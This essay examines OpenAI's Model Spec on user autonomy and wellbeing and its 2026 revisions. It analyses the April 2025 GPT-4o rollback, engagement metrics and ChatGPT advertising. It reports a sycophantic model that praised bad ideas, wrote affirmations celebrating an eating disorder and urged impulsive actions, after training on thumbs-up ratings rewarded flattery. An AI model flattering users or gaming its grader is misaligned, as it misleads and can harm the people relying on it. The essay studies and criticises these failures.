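# How OpenAI balances user autonomy and wellbeing in ChatGPT

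## What should ChatGPT do when a user's wishes and interests diverge?

Hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, to write, look things up and talk about their lives. The Model Spec, which OpenAI first published in May 2024, describes how the company's AI models, including those that run ChatGPT, should behave. OpenAI wants people to decide for themselves what to do with ChatGPT and to be better off for using it. These aims are compatible when a user asks for a recipe, but they may conflict when a user asks for flattery or a verdict on a marriage.

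A user might ask ChatGPT late in the evening to help her write a furious email to her manager. She wants it to hurt and plans to send it that night, but she may regret it by morning. Her autonomy, which is her ability to form her own views and make her own choices, seems to favor giving her the email. Her wellbeing, which is how well her life goes both now and later, seems to favor waiting. It would be paternalistic for ChatGPT to override or steer her choice for her own good, whether openly by refusing or covertly by giving her a softened draft and letting her believe it was the sharpest one available.

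A user's wishes and interests can overlap, though. If she has worked for two years to keep this job, a warning about the email serves a goal she has already chosen, while writing the insults without comment serves only what she has wanted for the last ten minutes. In much of its writing on the subject, OpenAI tries to allow for such a warning while leaving the decision to the user.

### Who can switch off which rule

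OpenAI starts from a ranking of instructions, which it calls the chain of command. The Model Spec dated 27 October 2025 (OpenAI, 2025) assigns a level of authority to every instruction, whether it is in the Spec itself or in a message. Instructions at a higher level override those at a lower level.

| Level | Who gives the instruction | Who can override it | Example from the Spec |
|---|---|---|---|
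| Root | OpenAI, only through the Spec and its detailed policies | Nobody | No hateful content about protected groups |
| System | OpenAI, through the Spec or a system message | OpenAI | No erotica outside contexts such as art or science |
| Developer | Businesses and programmers who build on OpenAI's models, plus some defaults from OpenAI | OpenAI; developers can explicitly change the defaults | Inform people about medical, legal and money matters without a professional's verdict |
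| User | The person typing, plus some defaults from OpenAI | OpenAI and developers; users can explicitly change the defaults | No gratuitous abuse of individuals |
| Guideline | OpenAI | Users and developers, even by context alone | No swearing |

Web pages, the output of software tools, passages the user quotes and the model's own earlier replies have no authority, so the model should treat them as information.

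The model first collects every instruction that might apply. It then discards any that conflict with a higher-level instruction, any that a later message at the same level contradicts or replaces, and any that seem to be mistakes, such as one missing a "not". It follows the wording and intent of the rest.

If a user wants help writing an angry email to her manager, she can override the rule against gratuitous abuse by explicitly asking for something scathing, because it is a user-level rule. A root-level rule prohibits slurs about the manager's religion, however she words the request. If she is using a company's email program and the company has told the model to keep every draft professional, the model should follow the company's instruction, because developers outrank users. Instructions in the manager's own message, which she has pasted in quotation marks, have no authority over the model,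 even if the message ends with an order to reply by nine.

OpenAI says it prefers to put as many rules as possible at guideline level, partly to avoid paternalism. An implicit cue can override a guideline, so a user who asks for a realistic pirate has allowed swearing without mentioning it. User-level defaults are harder to override. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that people need to be able to count on truthfulness and objectivity, so OpenAI wants any departure from them to start with an explicit instruction that everyone can see. A user who only seems to want praise hasn't turned off the rule against sycophancy (flattery or agreement at the expense of truth or the user's interests).

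A few of ChatGPT's protective rules are root-level, which means that even an adult who explicitly asks can't waive them. They cover self-harm, delusions and relationships with ChatGPT that crowd out human ones. These rules are paternalistic in the ordinary sense, and OpenAI evidently thinks the stakes justify that. The stakes of an angry email are far lower, so it calls for a gentler approach.

### Pushing back without taking over

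In its October 2025 text, OpenAI compares the model to a conscientious employee, who doesn't say yes to everything. The employee may politely push back when a request "runs counter to the user's best interests", as far as the context reveals them, while respecting the user's final decision. The word "may" permits pushback but doesn't require it.

Other passages limit this permission. If a user is having trouble with a colleague, the model can suggest ways to approach the colleague, but it should never message the colleague itself to sort things out. It must also stay within the agreed limits of a task, even if exceeding them seems to be in the user's best interest. The model shouldn't moralize either. In OpenAI's example, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should write the plan, and an answer that opens with ethical questions counts as a violation. So the model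 can tell the angry employee that she might lose her job over the email, but it shouldn't tell her that she is being unkind and ought to be ashamed.

A model needs some idea of what is good for people before it can push back for their sake, and OpenAI gives it a minimal one. Unless there is evidence to the contrary, the model should assume that users have a "weak preference" for self-actualization, kindness, the pursuit of truth and the general flourishing of humanity. This assumption helps the model interpret ambiguous requests, but OpenAI says it must never override explicit or implicit instructions from higher in the chain of command. If a user pastes in her manager's message and types only "help me answer this", the model can assume that she would rather be fair than cruel, but if she asks for a cruel reply, the assumption can't override her request. Oddly, OpenAI gives the section that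 contains this default a root-level label. The most likely reading is that nobody can stop the model from interpreting requests charitably, but almost anything the user says can override the conclusions it reaches that way.

In March 2026, OpenAI explained why it hadn't trained its models to weigh each instruction against an idea of the good. The company's goal is to benefit humanity, but it doesn't want its models to pursue that goal on their own initiative. If it trained them to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". It would rather have models follow the chain of command, even when some people dislike the result in a particular case. OpenAI also doesn't expect greater intelligence to solve the problem, since intelligence alone doesn't determine how to trade one value against another.

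This argument is good for abortion or tax policy, where it would be alarming for one company to repeat its opinion across hundreds of millions of conversations. It fits the email less well, because a friend who says "sleep on it" isn't making a moral ruling. OpenAI also makes a fair number of moral judgments anyway. It decided that ChatGPT should be kind and truthful by default, and that users may waive the rule against insults but not the one on exclusive relationships. OpenAI's best reply is that it makes these choices in public and lets users reverse most of them. This is a reasonable defense, but a weaker one for people who will never read the Spec and so never learn what they could change.

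### From the first draft to five values

The first draft of the Spec, OpenAI's *Large Language Model Spec* (2024), set out core objectives and advice on what to do when objectives or instructions conflict. OpenAI meant it to guide the researchers and data labelers who produce material for reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which people's judgments of answers shape the model. At the time, OpenAI had not yet used the draft in that form.

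By February 2025, OpenAI was promoting users' freedom to override much of its Model Spec. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* described most of the document as guidelines that users and developers could override within limits set at the platform level, which the root and system levels had replaced by October 2025. It also compared OpenAI's models to a "high-integrity human assistant" who should empower users to make their own best decisions, including by not steering them with an agenda.

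In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz liked much of that version but had some long-term worries. He worried that whoever controlled the top level could direct the whole system toward any objective, and that rules at the same level could conflict. He also thought a purely deontological approach, one made up of duties and prohibitions, "seems doomed" once models become capable enough. OpenAI has since conceded a little of this last point. In its March 2026 explanation, it wrote that explicit rules won't capture everything that matters, and that trust in more autonomous systems will increasingly depend on broader dispositions, such as reasoning well about human values in context.

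On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganized the Model Spec around five values. Models should be faithful to what people intend, keep harm to a minimum, be honest and transparent, support human agency, and act with care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now take more consequential actions and need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes the values. Faithfulness, which OpenAI calls the foundation, means understanding what matters to people and helping them pursue it. Supporting human agency means leaving people better able to understand their situation and to make and carry out their own choices. Care covers reliable work, respect for whatever social and professional norms apply, and attention to the situation of anyone the work affects.

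OpenAI also added defaults on supporting agency and following social norms, and guidance on how the model should use past conversations and stored memories to understand what a user wants. It removed most of its detailed style rules but kept the default of approaching questions objectively. Users can still ask the model to argue one side, but the model shouldn't assume they want this based on a guess about what they would like to hear.

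*OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model should now grasp what people actually want and not simply follow instructions word for word. The danger is that an appeal to what people "actually want" could also be used to justify paternalism. OpenAI addresses this directly in a passage that *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length, using an angry email as the example.

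OpenAI says a model is least useful in unforeseen cases if it follows instructions only literally or aims at immediate approval. It also doesn't want the model to privately decide what a user "really" wants, because that replaces the user's judgment with the model's. Instead, the model should consider how the user might respond to relevant information, consequences they have overlooked, or a chance to think more slowly, and it can raise these things when appropriate. But it may not treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as "a decision the user has already made". OpenAI says the same approach should apply to instructions from developers and from OpenAI itself.

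ChatGPT can write the furious email and point out that the user is most likely to regret the paragraph about the manager's divorce. It can also offer a calmer version alongside it, or ask whether she would like to look at it again in the morning. If she still wants the first version, she gets it. The model can't reason that because she will regret the email, she doesn't really want it and has in effect asked for a softer draft. The prediction may well be right, but she hasn't decided to soften the email, and until she does, the model has only her actual request to follow. Secretly softening the draft would also break the honesty rules, since by default the model may not covertly pursue a goal that changes its answers.

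A separate rule applies if ChatGPT can send the email as well as write it. The October 2025 text included a root-level rule that models should minimize side effects such as sending emails, especially when they are irreversible. The 2026 revision moved the rule to user level, where an explicit instruction can override it. Mowshowitz regretted the change, though he reports that, according to Anthropic's AI model Opus, it makes no practical difference given what users could already do.

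He had thought the old Spec solid, and he found the new one close to it in philosophy and practice, with the hierarchy essentially intact. His main new complaint is that many of the added examples have "overdetermined answers". Several considerations support the same answer, so the examples don't show a reader or a model what to do when considerations conflict.

The email example illustrates his point. A single warning is a minor imposition that the user can ignore, and hardly anyone would object to it. A far more instructive example would be a user who, while calm, writes, "If I ask you to help me attack my manager tonight, don't do it, whatever I say," and then asks for the email two hours later in the same conversation. Under the October 2025 procedure, the later message replaces the earlier one, so ChatGPT should write the email. Yet the earlier message was the sort of deliberate choice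 given weight in the passage on reflection, and ChatGPT could honor it without predicting what she would want, because she had already decided. One can argue for either response. The procedure at least ensures that users' earlier instructions can't stop them from getting help they want now.

Mowshowitz's other objection is that OpenAI cut most of the material in the older Spec's user-level sections "love humanity" and "be curious", along with language about kindness, as part of retiring its style guidance. "Loving humanity is not a 'style' to then retire," he writes. He would have moved it up the hierarchy. He also sees a widening contrast with Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which puts more weight on character and virtue.

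OpenAI could answer that care is now one of the five values, but care in the new sense mostly means attention to those affected, respect for professional norms, and reliable work, as one expects of a good accountant. This may be safer to ask of a product than warmth, which can cause a lot of trouble, but it gives the model less reason of its own to say anything about the email. A friend would speak up on seeing someone about to ruin herself, without first considering, as an accountant would, whether the matter was part of the job.

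This is the behavior OpenAI intends, but the company has said repeatedly, including in October 2026, that its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec. In March 2026, OpenAI explained that it usually writes the Spec to describe behavior zero to three months in the future. Training can lag behind a revision or produce behavior the Spec rules out. A model can also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently in a new situation. Alongside the March explanation, OpenAI published test scenarios to measure the gap between the Spec and its models' behavior, and reported broad improvement from older models to newer ones.

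### Users under 18

The case for letting the woman send her email depends on her being an adult who can weigh her job against an evening's satisfaction and will answer for the result. It is weaker for a fourteen-year-old, because teenagers are still developing the judgment that autonomy protects, and their parents have a legitimate say in their decisions that nobody has over an adult's email.

OpenAI created the system level of its chain of command partly so that it could vary rules with the characteristics of the user, and gives age as its example. A teenager can't switch off a system-level rule, but OpenAI can relax the same rule for adults.

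Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the conflict in a September 2025 statement on teen safety, freedom and privacy. He wanted to give adults as much freedom as possible without causing harm. For example, he said ChatGPT should not flirt by default but should do so if an adult asks. For teenagers, he put safety ahead of both privacy and freedom. He said OpenAI was building a system to estimate users' ages from how they use ChatGPT, and that it would apply the rules for minors when in doubt.

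In December 2025 OpenAI added Under-18 Principles to the Spec. PulseAugur's *OpenAI updates ChatGPT model spec with new safety principles for teens* lists four commitments: putting teen safety first, encouraging real-world support, treating teenagers in a way that suits their age, and being transparent. On riskier topics the model should offer safer alternatives and point towards offline help or, where necessary, the emergency services. With a fourteen-year-old writing a vicious message to a classmate, ChatGPT would plausibly mention parents and teachers more than an adult would tolerate.

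Adults' freedom depends most directly on telling adults from minors in the case of sexual content. After the first Spec appeared in May 2024, many users and developers told OpenAI they would welcome a "grown-up mode". The October 2025 version still barred erotica outside contexts such as art, science and news, but it said OpenAI was exploring how to allow erotica in age-appropriate settings while prohibiting sexual deepfakes and revenge porn. A root-level rule still forbids sexual content involving minors for everyone.

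Any such arrangement depends on estimating users' ages correctly. A fifteen-year-old who passes for an adult loses the protections. If the system takes a thirty-year-old for fifteen, she loses freedoms that OpenAI says are hers, and may have to give up some privacy to prove her age and get them back. Under Altman's rule for doubtful cases, more adults are restricted by mistake so that fewer teenagers go unprotected.

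## Why did OpenAI withdraw a GPT-4o update in April 2025?

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model most ChatGPT users were talking to at the time. It finished the rollout the next day, but by the following Monday it was withdrawing the update because the new version flattered people and agreed with them far too readily. OpenAI explained the withdrawal in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published within days, and in the longer *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May.

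One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential", according to the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). Another user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness. ChatGPT replied, "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew", which Bloomberg reported and DeepLearning.AI's *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats. OpenAI said the update also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

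OpenAI watched early usage over the weekend and decided by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation starts, as a quick, partial fix. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

The rollback restored a version from late March, which employees called GG, that was still sycophantic, though less so than the withdrawn update. Sam Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, GG was one of them. OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have meant losing gains in math, science and coding.

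### How training came to favor flattery

OpenAI already had a rule against flattery and automatic agreement. Under the February 2025 Model Spec, the assistant's job was to be useful to people, which ruled out flattering them or always agreeing, and anyone who asked for criticism of their work was supposed to get it. But GPT-4o's behavior came from its training, not from checking the rule before each answer, and a written rule affects a model's behavior only to the extent that training rewards compliance.

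OpenAI says it starts this training with a model that has already learned from a large body of text, and fine-tunes it on examples of ideal answers written by people or existing models. The next stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a prompt, and OpenAI's system scores them and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The score combines several reward signals, which measure whether an answer is correct, helpful or safe, whether it follows the Model Spec, and whether users like it. The relative weights of these signals shape the resulting model.

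For the April update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. This was reasonable to try, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users often give a thumbs-up as soon as they read an answer, before seeing how its advice turns out, and they sometimes reward an answer simply for agreeing with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

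A small calculation shows how this can happen. The numbers are illustrative, since OpenAI has given no weights in either account. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on quality and 0.3 on approval, while a flattering one scores 0.5 on quality and 0.9 on approval. The total reward is quality + *w* × approval, where *w* is the weight given to approval.

| Weight on approval (*w*) | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
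|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 0.6 | 0.98 | 1.04 |

When the weight on approval is above 0.5, the flattering answer scores higher overall, because it leads by 0.6 on approval and trails by only 0.3 on quality. The weight on quality hasn't changed, and it is still larger than the weight on approval when the latter is 0.6.

The same arithmetic may explain how OpenAI could test changes one at a time and miss the problem. If two changes each add the equivalent of 0.3 to the weight on approval, the frank answer still scores higher with either change alone, but the flattering answer scores higher with both. OpenAI says something similar happened when the update combined changes to user feedback, memory and the freshness of the data, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did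 so broadly.

Trained behavior can also differ from the written rule against sycophancy. Under the Spec, only an explicit instruction can switch that rule off, but when training uses a weighted sum, following the Spec is one consideration among several, and enough approval can outweigh it.

### Why the checks didn't stop it

Before launch, OpenAI evaluated the update on prepared test sets covering math, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. The results generally looked good, but none of the deployment evaluations specifically tracked sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users and high-stakes topics such as suicide and health, categories that don't include a well-meaning person with a bad business plan.

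The company also ran A/B tests, giving a small share of users the new model to compare their reactions with everyone else's. It looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI tested a handful of candidates this way. Four employees told them that users preferred the answers from one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI released HH as the April update.

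The A/B result was much weaker evidence than it looked, because OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn thumbs-up, so a test that counted thumbs-up was bound to favor it. OpenAI therefore used approval both to train the model and to choose among the finished candidates, and each use could make the product more flattering.

The remaining check was what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", in which experienced staff spend time talking to each new model. OpenAI says that some of these testers found the model's behavior slightly off, but that some were more concerned with changes in tone and style, and that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in the hands-on testing. According to The New York Times, however, a member of the Model Behavior team, which looks after ChatGPT's tone, said the team had found HH off. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe the complaint as being that the model was too eager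 to validate users and keep them talking. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

These accounts are hard to reconcile. OpenAI acknowledges that staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, so perhaps the concern circulated on Slack but never became a formal test finding. If so, the testers noticed the problem, and OpenAI gave their concern too little weight when deciding to release the update.

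The update's metrics were good, but a few experts were uneasy about it. OpenAI launched it because the users who had tried it liked it, a decision it later called "the wrong call". OpenAI deserves some sympathy, since a company that stopped for every vague misgiving would release very little. But the model could have been tested specifically for sycophancy. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, while OpenAI's own was still in progress.

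### What OpenAI promised, and what it has shown

In its first account, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. It promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction, to steer models away from sycophancy in training and system prompts, and to give users more control over ChatGPT's personality. The second account added changes to the launch process:

- OpenAI would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even on qualitative evidence and even when A/B tests looked good.
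- It would add sycophancy tests to the deployment process and improve its measures of whether models follow the Model Spec.
- Hands-on testing would count for more in the final decision.
- Some updates would go first to volunteers in an "alpha" phase.
- OpenAI would announce even subtle updates and describe their known limitations. It hadn't proactively announced the April update because it expected the change to be fairly subtle.

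The best evidence of improvement comes from OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report for the model that replaced GPT-4o as the default that August. OpenAI scored the model's answers for sycophancy in conversations resembling real ones and used the scores as a reward signal in training to penalize flattery. On an offline test where lower is better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast model 0.052 and its slower reasoning model 0.040. In early A/B tests on real traffic, sycophantic answers from the fast model were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

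Those are large drops. The measurement on real traffic matters more than the offline score, because a model trained against a sycophancy score may learn to avoid the flattery its grader recognizes and flatter people in subtler ways instead. The percentages are relative, so they don't show how often GPT-5 still flattered people. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-5s Are Alive*, judged that the fast model's sycophancy "still isn't great".

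OpenAI soon made GPT-5 warmer after users complained that it was too formal. This time it announced the change. In the announcement, quoted in the OpenAI developer forum thread *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, OpenAI promised small touches such as "Good question" rather than flattery and said internal tests had found no rise in sycophancy. So by then it was checking at least one personality change for the failure it had missed in April. In an October 2025 addendum to the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI published safety evaluations for another update to the default model.

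Less evidence is available for 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the model, released that September, had to pass alignment evaluations before staff could use it widely. A behavioral test can therefore now delay a model, although OpenAI introduced this one because of Astra's ability to hack and to act autonomously. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists the seven most important safety points about the launch. Sycophancy isn't one of them, and the list doesn't show whether flattery has become more or less common since GPT-5.

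### Do people prefer answers that harm them?

OpenAI's account rests on the idea that users sometimes approve of answers that are bad for them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first compared 11 models with people and found that the models endorsed users' past or planned actions 49% more often. One set of prompts consisted of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51% of the time. The comparison used a November 2024 version of GPT-4o (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, preprint), so the tendency existed months before the April update.

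They then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, people imagined themselves in a quarrel where the Reddit community had judged them at fault, then read an answer that either backed them or disagreed with them. In the third, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a conflict from their own lives with one of two versions of GPT-4o. The researchers had instructed one version to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable.

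After the live chats, people who had talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologizing. The effects were larger in the imagined quarrels, where participants also wrote a message to the other person. Of those who had read a sycophantic answer, 50% apologized or admitted fault in the message, compared with 75% of the others. Yet across the experiments people rated the sycophantic answers 9 to 15% higher in quality, and in the live chats they were 13% more likely to say they would use the sycophantic version again.

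People judged the quarrel differently depending on whether the answer took their side, but a friendlier tone made no significant difference. This result is relevant to the April vibe check, where some testers were preoccupied with tone. It also suggests that GPT-5 could say "Good question" without doing much harm.

However, the lack of a neutral condition is a real weakness in the design. The study compared flattery only with disapproval, so some of the preference may just be a dislike of being condemned. (The researchers found that people often took "neutral" answers as agreement anyway.) In the live chats, nobody had established who was at fault, so participants who came away more confident may have been right, and those who were scolded may not have deserved it. The imagined quarrels avoid this problem because they had an outside verdict, but the participants had nothing at stake.

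Evidence from ordinary use also supports this. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used Anthropic's privacy-preserving tools to search 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for those that could distort a user's beliefs, hand the user's moral judgments to the model, or lead the user to act against their own values. Severe risks were rare. The most common, distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, and in under 1% of those on software.

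The researchers also examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three kinds of risk, conversations with a moderate or severe risk got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The ratings come only from people who chose to give them, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a better answer. They also concern Claude, not ChatGPT, but OpenAI had added this same type of feedback to GPT-4o's training.

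A reward signal broader than thumbs ratings may do less harm. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which scores answers during training. Anthropic had trained it to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt Claude into taking over a user's judgment, generated 32 answers to each, and had the preference model pick the best. This barely changed how common disempowering answers were, so the preference model neither shared the apparent bias of the raw thumbs ratings nor corrected the problem.

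In conversations where harm seemed to have already happened, ratings fell well below average when people had acted against their own values, for instance by sending a message that Claude had drafted and then writing "it wasn't me", but stayed above average when people had come to believe something false. A user who recognizes a mistake can come back and correct an earlier thumbs-up, but someone who still believes a conspiracy theory has no reason to complain.

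So momentary approval is a poor guide to a user's interests in personal matters, and a company that trains on it heavily should expect its model to flatter users. Neither study establishes what people would want on reflection. Cheng and colleagues asked for ratings straight after the conversation, and didn't check a month later whether participants still preferred the version that had backed them. Some would surely say no. Others might knowingly choose the encouraging version, as the users who missed GPT-4o's warmth suggest. The Model Spec lets users ask for that encouragement, but giving a thumbs-up is not the same as asking for it.

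OpenAI has promised to favor long-term satisfaction, but the effect of that promise depends largely on how the company measures satisfaction. Users returned more often to HH, and participants in Cheng's study expected to return more often to the model that flattered them, so a measure based on return visits could reward the same behavior that the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings did.

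## What does OpenAI say ChatGPT is optimized for?

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (4 August 2025), published three months after the rollback, OpenAI explained in general terms how it judges whether ChatGPT is doing its job. The company says it wants to help people "thrive in all the ways you want". It wants them to make progress, learn something or solve a problem, and then get back to their lives. OpenAI doesn't define thriving, apparently leaving that to each user.

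OpenAI says it cares more about whether people leave ChatGPT having done what they came for, and doesn't measure success by time spent or clicks. It says "less time in the product" is often a sign that ChatGPT worked. But it does track whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because it sees this as evidence that ChatGPT is useful. It also expects people who get real help to subscribe "for the long haul". On this basis it tells users, "Our goals are aligned with yours."

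The same day, OpenAI began showing reminders during long sessions. The sample pop-up reads "is this a good time for a break?" and has two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". Neither button is labeled as a way to stop, and OpenAI didn't say how long a session must last before the reminder appears. The reminder is mild and anyone can dismiss it, which fits with OpenAI wanting adults to decide how they spend their time.

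OpenAI also said that more than 90 physicians in over 30 countries, including psychiatrists and pediatricians, had helped it write scoring guides for long conversations. Clinicians and human-computer interaction researchers would criticize its methods and stress-test its safeguards, and it was setting up an advisory group on mental health, youth development and human-computer interaction. Most of this work was about how ChatGPT responds at critical moments, such as when a user is in distress, rather than what the company should count as success.

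### Two users, several measures

Suppose one person asks ChatGPT a tax question once a month and gets a good answer in five minutes, while another confides in it for two hours every night. Over a 30-day month, the measures in OpenAI's post rank these two users very differently.

| Measure | Tax user | Nightly user | Who ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent | 5 minutes | 3,600 minutes | Nightly user |
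| Daily return | 1 day in 30 | 30 days in 30 | Nightly user |
| Monthly return | Yes | Yes | Neither |
| Likelihood of subscribing | Low, since free use is enough | Higher, to avoid usage limits | Nightly user |
| Did what they came for | Yes | Hard to say | Tax user, probably |
| Benefit | Small but fairly certain | Anything from large to negative | Unknown |

OpenAI has given up time spent, the measure in the first row, which counts the nightly user 720 times as much as the tax user. Daily return still counts the nightly user more, but by a smaller factor. Only monthly return counts the two equally, because it ignores nearly everything about them.

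Someone who uses ChatGPT every night may be doing well, such as a recent widow who can't sleep but sees friends during the day. Another nightly user may have stopped calling her sister because ChatGPT is easier to talk to. OpenAI's usage figures would look the same in both cases.

OpenAI argues that it shares its users' goals because people who are helped by ChatGPT will subscribe. This is plausible, but a subscription doesn't prove that ChatGPT has helped someone. People can also keep paying out of habit or because ChatGPT flatters them, as it did in the April update that OpenAI withdrew for that reason.

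In OpenAI's defense, a subscription business has some reason to want its customers to finish quickly, as long as they don't cancel. A subscriber pays the same monthly fee however long she talks, and every extra hour uses more of the company's computing power. Social media companies, which sell advertising, have no such reason. But people keep subscriptions to things they find hard to give up as well as to things they value.

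A better measure would be whether people say, some weeks later, that an answer helped and that they are glad they spent the time. OpenAI says it is improving how it measures "real-world usefulness over the long term", but in August 2025 it gave no method or results.

### The model's goals and the company's

OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec has a root-level rule, "No other objectives", that bars the model from pursuing revenue or upselling for OpenAI or any other language model provider. OpenAI gives the example of a user on the free plan who is short of money and mostly needs coding hints and help with emails. The model should compare the plans and say that the free one may well be enough. Telling the user to upgrade would violate the rule. The model may recommend a paid plan when it clearly fits the user's goals, but OpenAI acknowledges a potential conflict of interest and wants the model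 to be careful.

The forbidden goals include revenue, self-preservation, gathering resources, and enforcing law or morality. Engagement isn't listed, but the list is open-ended, so a model that tried to keep people talking for its own purposes would still break the rule.

A more serious limit is that the rule governs what a model pursues, not how OpenAI chooses between models. Suppose the company tests two versions, neither of which pursues revenue, and releases the one that brings more people back each day. The released model can follow "No other objectives" perfectly and still behave in ways that serve OpenAI's growth, because the company did the optimizing when it chose that version. In March 2026 OpenAI noted that the Spec also contains public commitments about training intent and deployment. These commitments can cover this kind of choice, but outsiders can't check them by reading transcripts,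 as they can with a rule about upselling.

The October 2025 text also has a user-level rule about the length of conversations. The model should ask questions to tailor its help, "not merely to keep the conversation going". It should also avoid trying to end the conversation, for instance by closing an answer with "Enjoy!" when the user hasn't said goodbye. If the user writes "Talk to you later!", the model should say goodbye too, and asking whether there is anything else counts as a violation. The model may ask that if the user has only said thank you. In voice conversations, it should typically answer a clear, self-contained question without adding a question of its own.

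These instructions are less contradictory than they appear, since each lets the user decide when to stop. That works well for the tax user. The nightly user may never signal that she wants to stop, and if she talks about her mental health, the model must never change the subject or quit the conversation. OpenAI has a good reason for this, because someone in distress shouldn't feel dismissed. But the rules leave the model little room to suggest that two hours is enough for one night, so that suggestion is left largely to the pop-up.

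OpenAI's October 2026 revision probably removed the advice on questions and goodbyes, which was part of the style guidance that OpenAI mostly retired. Style is now meant to depend more on users' preferences, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). The revenue rule probably survived, because it was part of the chain of command, which Mowshowitz found fundamentally unchanged. A model could still infer from the new value of human agency that it shouldn't ask questions just to keep someone talking, but an explicit rule is easier to train on and test.

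### Growth targets and advertising

Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that in October 2025, two months after the post, ChatGPT head Nick Turley declared a "Code Orange" over competition. He told staff that the newer, safer version wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

This doesn't literally contradict the August post, since OpenAI had said that it watched daily return, and a daily user may stay for only a minute. But if daily use falls because people are solving their problems faster, a company that only watches the figure can accept the fall, while a team with a 5% target has to do something about it.

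The Wall Street Journal reported that in December 2025 Altman declared a "code red" and told employees to improve ChatGPT, partly through better use of "user signals". Those signals include one-click feedback, which OpenAI had relied on too heavily for the April update, but by December OpenAI also had tests for sycophancy.

Advertising changed the incentives more directly. OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test ads in ChatGPT, and in February it began showing them to US adults on the free and cheapest paid plans. In its principles for the tests, OpenAI said that ads would not influence answers, advertisers would not see conversations, and users could turn off personalization or pay for a plan without ads. It also said it would keep ads away from sensitive topics such as health, mental health and politics. It repeated that it doesn't optimize for time spent in ChatGPT and said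 it puts users' trust ahead of revenue.

Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who had spent two years at OpenAI, resigned as the ad tests began and explained her decision in The New York Times. She didn't think advertising was wrong in itself. She expected the first ads to follow OpenAI's principles but feared that later ones wouldn't, because the company was building a business with strong incentives to override its own rules. She was also troubled that people had confided in ChatGPT about their health, relationships and beliefs, thinking it had no ulterior motive. OpenAI argues that advertising pays for wider access, including for people who can't afford a subscription.

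A free service with ads may well do more good than a better one that most people can't afford. But ads weaken the best argument that OpenAI and its users share the same goals, which was that extra hours of use cost the company money. The longer someone on the free plan chats about films, the more chances OpenAI has to show her an ad. If she talks about her depression instead, the rule on sensitive topics should remove most of the incentive to keep her chatting, provided that OpenAI's system recognizes the topic.

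### "Should I break up with my boyfriend?"

In the August post, OpenAI promised to guide people through personal challenges without deciding for them. If a user asks "Should I break up with my boyfriend?", ChatGPT should help the user think it through by asking questions and weighing pros and cons, rather than give an answer. OpenAI said new behavior for high-stakes personal decisions would arrive soon.

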